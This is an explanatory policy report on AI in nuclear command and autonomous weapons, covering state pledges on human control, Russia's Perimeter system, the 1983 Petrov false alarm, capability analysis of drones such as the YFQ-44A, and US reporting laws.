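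In its strategy, Britain promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out such use. Russia's wording allows a machine some role as long as the human role is decisive. Russia also opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle of meaningful human control.

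Press summaries sometimes make these promises sound broader than they are. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) described the 2024 US–China understanding as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only "the decision to use" them. China could use AI to detect missiles, and the United States could use it to draft options, without breaking the agreement.

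An earlier statement by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued in January 2022, does not mention AI. In the text published by the Russian news agency TASS, the five states said they intended to strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by a software fault would be unintended, but a government could try to prevent one with better software as well as human checks.

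North Korea's law is the hardest text to interpret. It provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces. This could mean that a machine fires when contact with the leadership is lost, or that officers have standing orders to fire. Standing orders seem more likely, because North Korea has a small arsenal and there is little public evidence that it has the sensors such a machine would need. The law also gives the country's leader sole command of the nuclear forces.

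### The US statute

Congress addressed the subject in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* gives most of the wording. The section makes it US policy that using AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways AI could do so: by affecting how weapons function, by affecting how crews validate messages from their commanders, or by weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

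That last phrase applies only after the president has decided. It covers sending the order and carrying out the launch, both of which require people to act. The quoted policy sets no standard for the warning or advice the president receives before deciding, so the statute is narrower than the 2022 promises.

The policy is also weak as law. Congress enacted it under the heading "Sense of Congress", which lawmakers use for statements of opinion, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Its published wording uses "should" and contains no penalty. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control.

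The campaign group Encode, which helped develop Section 1638, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while "ensuring" that final authorisation stays with people. The text supports the first part of this reading, but "ensuring" is too strong for a provision that sets out for officials what should not happen.

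### The US–China talks of 2026

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026, partly out of alarm at what newer AI models could do. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet on the September summit in Washington, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the countries set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. China's account, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), added that AI "must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

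On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), China's official account of the meeting, reports that Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

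Bessent described a firmer result the day after the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

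A nuclear attack would be a major operation, so Bessent's version covers it. But "involved" is weaker than the "human control" that the two countries endorsed in 2024, since a person who only monitors a system is involved in it. The new understanding also extends to conventional war, where its value depends on what counts as "major". It adds very little to the nuclear commitment because it is an oral account by one side's treasury secretary.

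Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI or human control. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

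The incident channel could still help in a crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, adds there that each country would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Each government could learn of faults in the other's systems through such a channel, but it would not limit what either one automates.

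### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in case a surprise attack killed its leaders before they could order a response. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, described it publicly in 1993. The fullest account for general readers is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

By these accounts, Perimeter is normally dormant, and three conditions must hold before it can trigger a strike:

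1. The leadership has activated it during a crisis.
2. Sensors that measure light, ground tremors, radiation and air pressure show nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The system has lost contact with the political leadership and the General Staff.

The power to launch then passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket sent such an order and a heavy missile took off in response. The system entered service in early 1985.

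According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered and rejected a fully automatic version that would have launched without the officers. Some Russian press accounts still describe an automatic mode. Yarynich's account deserves more weight because he worked on the system, but Russia has not published technical documents to confirm it. The officers' orders are also secret, so it is unclear whether they are allowed to refuse to launch once the conditions for launch are met. They would know little about the outside world beyond what the sensors showed and that the communication lines were silent.

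Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who feared losing the chance to retaliate might launch on a warning that turned out to be false. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for actual explosions, knowing that a response would follow even if he died. The argument is good as long as the sensors work and the other side knows about the system, but the Soviet Union kept it secret. Britain deals with the same problem without such sensors by having each prime minister write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

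Evidence about Perimeter's present state comes mostly from a few Russian statements. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had improved it. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Trump in July 2025, but this was a taunt, not evidence of the system's condition. It is unclear from these statements whether the improvements include AI, though Perimeter's logic, as Yarynich described it, does not require it.

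### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

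Petrov reported the alarm as false. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The radars could not yet have detected such missiles, so the lack of confirmation proved little at first. Investigators traced the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it register on the satellite's sensor as rocket engines.

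Petrov drew on knowledge that the computer lacked. It was designed to recognise launches and could not assess whether five missiles made sense as the start of a nuclear war. He also knew how immature the software was. He had trained as an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who might have followed the procedure and passed on the warning.

It is harder to say whether Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch anything, and his superiors would have assessed the warning before it reached the Soviet leader. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the popular account exaggerates the danger. Petrov put his confidence at the time that the warning was false at about 50 percent. His reasoning could also have failed, because an attacker might have begun with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet command. Petrov's expectations led him to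 doubt false data, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data in 1988 because of what they expected. No rule could have settled in advance whether he or the crew should trust the data or their expectations.

In November 1979, someone loaded an exercise scenario into a live computer at the US warning centre, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's reasoning about numbers would not have exposed this false alarm, because the attack looked as large as officers expected a real one to be. The officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected any missiles.

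### How AI could shape the decision without making it

A warning system with AI might combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into one estimate of whether an attack has begun. Such a system could have recognised the reflections of sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm and spared Petrov the decision. It could also remove the check that exposed the 1979 false alarm, which was to compare the warning with radar data. Officers who see only the combined estimate may not notice that the radars show nothing, and if one model processes all the sensor data, a single flaw can affect every source.

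Training such a model is difficult because no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to use test launches and simulations. Suppose a model does well on these, correctly classifying 98 percent of simulated attacks and 98 percent of harmless events. In real life, suspicious readings might come from harmless events 100 times as often as from attacks. Out of 101 such readings, the model would flag the one attack and about two of the harmless events. An alarm would therefore be right only about a third of the time, but a president who heard "98 percent accurate" might think an attack was almost certain.

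AI could also influence the advice a president receives. Software might rank the attack options, predict the casualties from each, or estimate how many minutes remain. If it ranked waiting last or left it out, a president with eight minutes to decide might never consider waiting. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, would make this more likely. The president would still make the decision, so this would not break any promise that covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons.

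In the 2022 working paper, the three governments also promised to maintain a deliberate process that gives leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". Faster analysis could help them keep that promise by giving leaders more time to question their advisers, but armed forces could also use the time saved to shorten the whole process. Guaranteeing leaders a minimum amount of time to decide would probably protect human judgment more than another promise to keep someone in the loop.

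### What outsiders can check

The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of how states may use AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing human control. War on the Rocks notes that the new US–China arrangements also have no means of verification. Past arms treaties let inspectors count missiles and launchers, which satellites can also photograph, but a photograph of a command bunker does not show whether the officer inside can overrule a computer.

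Nuclear-armed states withhold most of the information outsiders would need to judge AI's role in a launch decision. The United States has not published a list of the AI tools in its nuclear command system, the procedures for presenting their output to the president, or its criteria for which actions are "critical". Russia has not published the rules for activating Perimeter. China's warning network and the orders behind North Korea's "automatic" strike are at least as obscure.

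Some of this secrecy is justified, because a government that showed rivals its warning software would also show them how to fool it. Budgets, contracts and officials' testimony can reveal that a country is buying AI for nuclear command, but they seldom show what the software may do in a crisis. A government could publish its definition of a critical action, or the minimum number of independent sensors that must confirm an attack, without exposing the code. Rivals would still have to trust that its forces follow those rules.

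## How do analysts tell an announced capability from a latent one?

Analysts seldom get to examine a weapon's software, so they have to use official statements, budgets, tests, leaks and wreckage to infer whether it can choose its own targets. Press reports on these sources often confuse three kinds of capability. An *announced* capability is a function that the system's owner or maker has publicly said it has. A *latent* capability is a function that the system could perform after a change of setting, software or permission, whether or not anyone has used it. An *undisclosed* capability already works, but its owner keeps it secret.

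If a drone has a camera and an AI processor, engineers could probably give it software that searches for trucks. That makes the search function a latent capability, but it doesn't show that the software exists. A common mistake is to treat a latent capability like this as an undisclosed one. Some readers also wrongly assume that a function doesn't exist because nobody has announced it.

### One drone in four situations

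Suppose an army buys a small attack drone with a camera, a radio and an image processor. Its maker advertises that the drone can follow a vehicle once the pilot has marked it. With different software, the same drone could search for vehicles by itself. The status of the search function can change without any change to the hardware.

| Software, settings and orders | What the owner has told the public | Status of the search function |
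|---|---|---|
| The drone has no search software | Nothing | Latent, because engineers would have to add the software |
| Engineers have added and tested a search mode, then switched it off | Nothing | Undisclosed, and one setting away from use |
| The drone has a search mode, but orders forbid crews to use it | The ministry has shown the mode to reporters | Announced, and one order away from use |
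| Crews have orders to use the search mode | Nothing | Undisclosed, and in use |

The terms overlap because "announced" and "undisclosed" refer to what the owner has told the public, while "latent" refers to what would have to change before a crew could use the function. The search mode in the third row, for example, is both announced and latent.

The drone would look the same in a photograph in all four cases. Some weapons can also change mode during a mission. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), mentions the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move between semi-autonomy and full autonomy as the mission, the surroundings or the legal limits require. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues,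 2025) describes loitering munitions that may shift between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the AI executes.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table ranks evidence by how well it shows that a weapon has a function for selecting targets. An analyst asking whether an army *permits* that function would rank written orders and official policy first.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can prove | Typical error |
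|---|---|---|
| Wreckage with readable software | Which sensors and functions the weapon had | Analysts take an ability as proof that a crew used it |
| Manuals | Which modes exist, and what crews must do in each | The text may be out of date or describe a mode that crews never use |
| Tests | That the weapon performed the function at least once, in those conditions | Owners publicise successes and reveal little about failures |
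| Leaks | Functions or practices that the owner hides | A source may have seen only part of the matter, or have a grudge |
| Official statements | What a government is willing to defend in public | Careful wording may understate autonomy |
| Footage | What the weapon hit | Armies choose what to publish, and viewers can't see who selected the target |
| Budgets and contracts | What the owner wants, and whom it pays | Readers mistake money for a working weapon |
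| Makers' advertising | What the maker hopes to sell | It overstates autonomy |

Wreckage is the strongest evidence of what a weapon can do only if investigators can read its software. If they can recover only the processor, that is weaker evidence than a manual, as in the dispute over which targets Russia's V2U drone can select. Manuals are strong evidence because crews depend on them, so the people who write them have little reason to exaggerate, but armies publish few manuals for new weapons.

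Advertising tends to overstate a weapon's autonomy and official statements tend to understate it, because they have different audiences. A company wants buyers to believe that one soldier can run dozens of drones. A ministry wants to reassure voters, allies and courts, so it emphasises the person who approves the attack. But a government may sometimes exaggerate what a weapon can do to frighten an enemy, and a maker may play down a weapon's autonomy after bad publicity, as the Kargu-2's maker may have done.

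Several sources are better than one only if they are independent. The many articles about the "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar, for example, count as one source.

### What the inventories count

SIPRI's survey is nine years old, but it remains a useful baseline because its researchers explained how they counted. They spent a year collecting data on systems in use or under development in China and 11 other large arms-producing countries. They used industry guides, company websites, news articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, often without success, and colour-coded their information by reliability.

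By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. At least 154 had some autonomous function for targeting, which could be as limited as tracking an object. SIPRI divided these 154 as follows:

- 50 were decision aids, and a person decided whether to attack.
- 31 helped operators in the same way, but SIPRI could not tell whether they could also attack by themselves. Most were air-defence systems.
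- 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement. Most protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, generally under supervision.
- 24 were unarmed or possibly unarmed, and found targets for others.

The figure of 49 is uncertain. SIPRI says in a footnote to it that open sources could not show whether the recognition software was connected to automated fire control, which would let a weapon attack without approval. If the footnote is in the right place, even the 49 are unconfirmed. But it would make more sense beside the 31 unclear systems and may be misplaced. In that case, the true number in the dataset is between 49 and 80, depending on how many of the 31 could also fire by themselves.

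The survey also describes older technology. In 2017 most target-recognition software could identify only large, distinct military objects such as tanks, aircraft and submarines. It relied on simple features such as shape or speed, and SIPRI found machine learning used for this purpose only in experiments. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used target-recognition software to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian, though South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, retired by then, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

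SIPRI allowed for latent capability by including unarmed systems, partly because armies might arm them later. But it left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes because mapping them would have required a separate study. Including them would greatly change any count of weapons that can find a target after launch.

Later surveys mostly give examples. *Where to draw the line* (2017), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, came out in the same month as SIPRI's report and identifies "a number of systems" that can select and attack targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) found that more companies in more countries were adding autonomous functions, and that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had a greater presence. PAX's *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* presents ten weapons chosen to show the variety. These surveys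 are good evidence that the technology has spread, but they can't show how many such weapons exist.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a group of AI and military researchers, used public data to list 26 systems from 2019 to 2024, classing 14 as deployed, nine as demonstrated and three as in development. To qualify, a system must need AI to work, and the AI must contribute to decisions about lethal force or advise on them, with or without human oversight. The list therefore includes Maven and Lavender, which don't fire weapons, but would exclude a Phalanx-type gun that follows fixed rules, the kind of weapon that makes up most of SIPRI's 49.

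The word "deployed" can also mislead, because it describes the whole product rather than its most autonomous function. The list includes the Kargu as deployed, but this doesn't show that anyone has used it without a pilot. The researchers write that Estonia's THeMIS ground robot, also listed as deployed, has autonomous navigation but only "potentially" autonomous targeting.

These totals can't be compared to measure a trend because they use different definitions and cover different countries. Five of the 26 systems in the newer list come from Estonia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine, which SIPRI did not cover. Twelve of the 26 are American, which may reflect how openly US companies advertise as much as who is ahead.

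All these inventories miss undisclosed capabilities, and they handle latent ones badly. If an army adds a search mode to 10,000 drones, the number of entries stays the same. One entry may represent a single prototype or a weapon that both sides use every day. The lists also don't record the orders crews operate under, so they can't show how often a weapon attacks without approval.

### The X-62A and the combat drones

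The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US military modified to be flown by software. *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that AI had flown the jet in dogfights against a piloted F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programme began with simulations, in which AI agents won all five contests against human pilots. Those agents did not yet follow safety rules, including limits that prevent damage to the jet. AI first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, and the dogfights followed in September 2023.

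Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Journalists later watched a flight with then Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader* (2024) describes the jet flying at more than 550 miles an hour and passing within 1,000 feet of its opponent.

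AI flight of a fighter is therefore an announced capability with strong evidence behind it. The same is not true of weapons release. Kendall said after his flight that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons, but this was an opinion about what AI could do. He also promised that the Air Force would always have human oversight when weapons are used. The published accounts describe the X-62A manoeuvring against another jet, not firing at it. But software that wins dogfights has to work out when a shot would hit, so the missing steps were probably a connection to a real weapon and permission to use it.

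The Air Force has since taken the first of those steps with a different aircraft. It is buying drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside its fighters. Trevithick (2026) reported on 15 July, in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, that one made by Anduril had become the first US drone of this type to fire a live air-to-air missile.

The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes a general saying that the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Anduril's account, which Trevithick quotes, shows how both can be true. The drone's software received data on a target's position, an operator selected the target and ordered the attack,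 and the drone fired. Under the Pentagon's definition, this makes the drone semi-autonomous.

Whether the drone is an autonomous weapon depends on what a pilot may enter as a parameter. If it accepts only "attack this aircraft now", a person selects every target. If it also accepts "attack any enemy fighter in this area for the next ten minutes", it is an autonomous weapon, even though a pilot set the parameters. The Air Force's release doesn't list which parameters are allowed. The Air Force also promises that an operator keeps command of the drone "at all times", so the drone would have to hold its fire if it lost its radio link, but the release doesn't mention jamming.

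The July test used a digital target, so it showed that the drone could launch a missile when ordered, but not that it could recognise a real aircraft. According to Trevithick, Turkish and Australian drones had already fired missiles at real target drones in December 2025, and the Australian one hit its target.

In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave general instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which tasks the drone performed or any details of the software. An analyst would need that information to tell whether the drone chose anything besides its route.

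The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones by 2032, out of a planned 1,000, and has asked for $996.5 million to buy them in fiscal 2027. The pilots who direct them may struggle to keep up. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said on 1 December that operators already face a mental load that is "literally overwhelming". Cropsey assumed that a person would make the "lethal decisions" and wanted software to make those decisions simpler. His remarks support the Air Force's promise, but they also suggest why the service might later loosen it, since a pilot without time to approve each shot could approve a whole class of shots in advance.

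### Replicator and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

When the Pentagon announced its Replicator drone programme in August 2023, it set itself a two-year deadline. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. That was a forecast, and a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell him whether the department was formally assessing any such weapon.

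By 2025 Replicator was "limping along" (Defense One, 2026), and Congress was criticising its slow progress. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the entire portfolio to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command. DefenseScoop (2026) found officials "tight-lipped" about what the new group did.

The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a separate budget reconciliation bill, and Congress had not approved either part by mid-October. If Congress approved only the $1 billion, the group would have more than four times its previous budget but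 less than 2 percent of the amount requested.

Officials have described the purpose of the money only in general terms. The acting Pentagon comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the group was testing drones and "orchestration tools for autonomy" with companies. Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told senators in his opening statement in March that its mission was to "synchronize operational demand with technical innovation and industrial capacity". In September he declined to discuss particular programmes because "all of our systems are all classified", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). He did say that special forces soldiers at one exercise were using six to eight different drone systems, each requiring different skills, and that he wanted to standardise on one or two.

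The Pentagon kept reorganising its work on unmanned systems. Its memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* created a manager whose listed portfolio includes software for autonomy, AI and swarming. Seapower (2026) reported in July that this manager would directly oversee the autonomous warfare group and the department's other drone work. In October the group became part of a new task force within Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

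Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", MeriTalk reported. A project called Agincourt is to establish it by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service would also form its own component of the command. UA.News writes that the plan needs congressional approval. National Law Review specifies that the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and its special powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation.

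In these announcements, "authorities" refers to control over money, purchasing and staff, not permission to release weapons. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the planned command's drones, even if it owned 100,000 of them. The budget and the reorganisation show that the Pentagon wants many more autonomous systems and the software to coordinate them, but not what these systems may attack or who must approve an attack.

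National Law Review reports that an Army memorandum of 1 October calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. In military usage, "fires" means attacks with weapons such as artillery and missiles. The Army could mean a launcher that drives itself and shoots when a soldier orders it to, or one that finds its own targets. Analysts often read too much into budgets and plans, and this phrase alone does not prove that the Army means the second kind. The technical requirements that the Army gives to bidders would be better evidence.

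Better evidence may come from using the systems. Report's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026) cites a Pentagon statement that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems the military keeps. All three would produce records of how the weapons behaved, but the Pentagon has not promised to publish them.

### How little silence proves

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an army has a drone that can select its own targets, and the army has not announced one. The more often armies with such drones disclose them, the more the analyst should lower the estimate.

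Imagine that 100 armies have the drone and 100 don't. If one in ten owners discloses it, 90 owners stay silent. The 100 armies without the drone are silent too, assuming none makes a false claim. So 90 of the 190 silent armies, or about 47 percent, have the drone, which is barely below the 50 percent we started with. If nine in ten owners disclose it, only 10 of the 110 silent armies have it, or about 9 percent.

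In general, if *p* is the estimate before considering silence and *d* is the chance that an owner discloses the capability, the new estimate is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

An owner's silence is therefore good evidence that a capability doesn't exist only if such owners usually disclose what they have. Companies that export weapons probably do, because they want buyers to know about every function, although they may describe some functions only in private. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group rarely does, because all its systems are classified. The US military can also keep much larger things secret. Defense One reported that in September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink revealed that the military has weapons in orbit, and that the new head of the Space Force said "it was time" to admit it.

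Nobody can measure the disclosure rate directly, because capabilities that are still secret can't be counted. An analyst can only try several rates and show how much the answer changes. The starting estimate matters as well. If an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that a capability exists and assumes that owners disclose one time in ten, silence should lower the estimate to about 9 percent, so the capability remains unlikely.

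A refusal to comment can raise the estimated probability that an army has a capability if armies without it tend to deny having it. Suppose 100 of 200 armies have a certain drone. When reporters ask, all 100 decline to comment, while half of the other armies decline and half deny having it. Two thirds of the armies that decline then have the drone, compared with half of all the armies. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's shift from a denial in 2019 to no comment in 2023 is evidence that senior reviews of autonomous weapons had begun, but it is weak evidence because the department may have adopted a rule against discussing any reviews.

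### When "latent" is worth saying

One objection to the term "latent capability" is that it applies to almost any guided weapon. A crew can fire a heat-seeking missile with no target in mind and let it home in on something hot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics make a similar complaint about the US definition of autonomous weapons, which they say could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. If every missile and every drone with a camera has a latent ability to select targets, the term doesn't help anyone decide which ones deserve attention.

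The distinction between announced and latent capabilities is more useful if analysts specify how long it would take to make a latent capability operational, how much that would cost and whether outsiders could see it happening. The estimates below are rough and assume an army with competent engineers.

| Change | Time | Cost | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew switches on a search mode that the drone already has | Seconds | None | Probably not |
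| A commander lifts an order that forbids the mode | Minutes to days | None | Only if someone publishes or leaks the new order |
| Engineers load new recognition software | Hours if they have it ready, months if they must train and test it | Mostly staff time and data | Rarely |
| A factory adds cameras and processors to drones that lack them | Weeks to months | New parts for every drone | Perhaps, from purchases or wreckage |
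| An air force develops an armed combat aircraft from an experimental jet | Years | Very high | Yes, from budgets and tests |

It is fair to call the first three changes "latent" because an army could make them during a war without altering the weapon's appearance. "Technically possible" is a more accurate term for the last two.

The heat-seeking missile is an awkward case because firing it blindly takes no extra time or money. But a missile that flies toward any source of heat can't reliably tell a tank from a burning car, so few commanders would want to use it that way. Analysts should therefore also ask whether a weapon would perform the function well enough for anyone to rely on it. A drone with trained recognition software might, so a latent capability is harder to dismiss in newer weapons.

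Whether the YFQ-44A has a latent ability to select its own targets depends on software that the Air Force has not described. If the drone already accepts a type of target and an area as parameters, the Air Force would only have to change an order to let it select targets. If it accepts only individual targets, engineers would have to write and test new software, which might take months. In either case, the Pentagon could approve the change without announcing it, and the aircraft would look the same as it did in July.

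## What would have to be disclosed to measure the gap?

Armed forces and arms makers hold most of the records that would show how far their weapons' real abilities differ from the announced ones. These records cover what a weapon can do, what its owner permits it to do, and what it has done. A government could disclose a record without publishing it, by showing it only to a parliamentary committee, an inspector or a treaty partner.

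### Which record would answer which question

The last column of this table lists what each audience could probably see without learning how to defeat the weapon. Few governments disclose this much today.

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon select its own targets? | A list of its modes, with test results for each | The public could learn whether such a mode exists; legislators and inspectors could see the results |
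| How often does it mistake something harmless for a target? | Counts of false alarms in realistic tests | The public could see a rough range; legislators could see exact figures |
| May crews use the mode? | Approvals, waivers and rules of use | The public could see how many approvals and waivers exist; legislators could see which weapons they cover |
| How carefully do officers check proposed targets? | Time stamps, the documents each reviewer opened, and rejection rates | The public could see yearly totals; inspectors could see samples |
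| Who or what selected the target of a particular attack? | The engagement log and the software version in use | Investigators could see both, as could a treaty partner that had questioned the attack |
| Why did an attack go wrong? | The incident report | The public could see a summary; legislators could see the whole report |

The most useful record differs by case. For Russia's V2U drone, it would be the list of modes, because investigators already know that some versions carry no radio. For the United States, it would be the approvals and waivers. For Lavender, it would be the time stamps and rejection rates, because the dispute is about how officers used the software.

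Each audience can also check something the others can't. Legislators can press their own ministry for answers, but they see only their own government's files. An inspector from a treaty body could compare the files with the weapons. Reporters and researchers can compare a published figure with wreckage, footage and witness accounts. A treaty partner has the strongest motive to look for false statements, so governments are least willing to show it anything.

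### What US law already requires

Congress has put three reporting duties into recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set military policy:

- Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09, and why it made the change.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires regular reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the US military has approved and deployed.
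- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of waivers under the directive.

If the Pentagon complies with these provisions, a few committees should know most of what the public doesn't know about approvals and waivers. No report or notice under them is known to be public.

The 2024 provision could help settle whether the Pentagon has updated the directive. If the Pentagon met the White House's deadline of 3 September, the committees should have received notice by 3 October, even if the new text never appeared on the department's website. A committee member could confirm that a notice had arrived without revealing its contents.

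None of the three provisions covers how often the weapons make mistakes or what they have done in combat. The provisions also don't cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets but is not a weapon.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026), would write the Pentagon's reviews into law. It would require a first review before the Pentagon starts prototyping, whereas today a laboratory can build and test an autonomous prototype without one. The Pentagon's head of research would verify each weapon and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. Each verification would last three years, and weapons exempted under the old process would also need one.

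The bill would also cover "artificial intelligence capabilities", which might include targeting software. But it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that Maven is exempt.

The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive doesn't define. It sorts weapons into two levels by the risk that a failure would pose to human life, with little or no risk at Level 1 and moderate to high risk at Level 2. The levels don't specify how much a person must know or decide before an attack, so the phrase would stay nearly as vague as it is now.

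Congress would gain the most from the bill's clause on weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defense secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's general requirements only after a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days, and an objection from any one committee would block the exemption. Existing law only requires the Pentagon to inform the committees.

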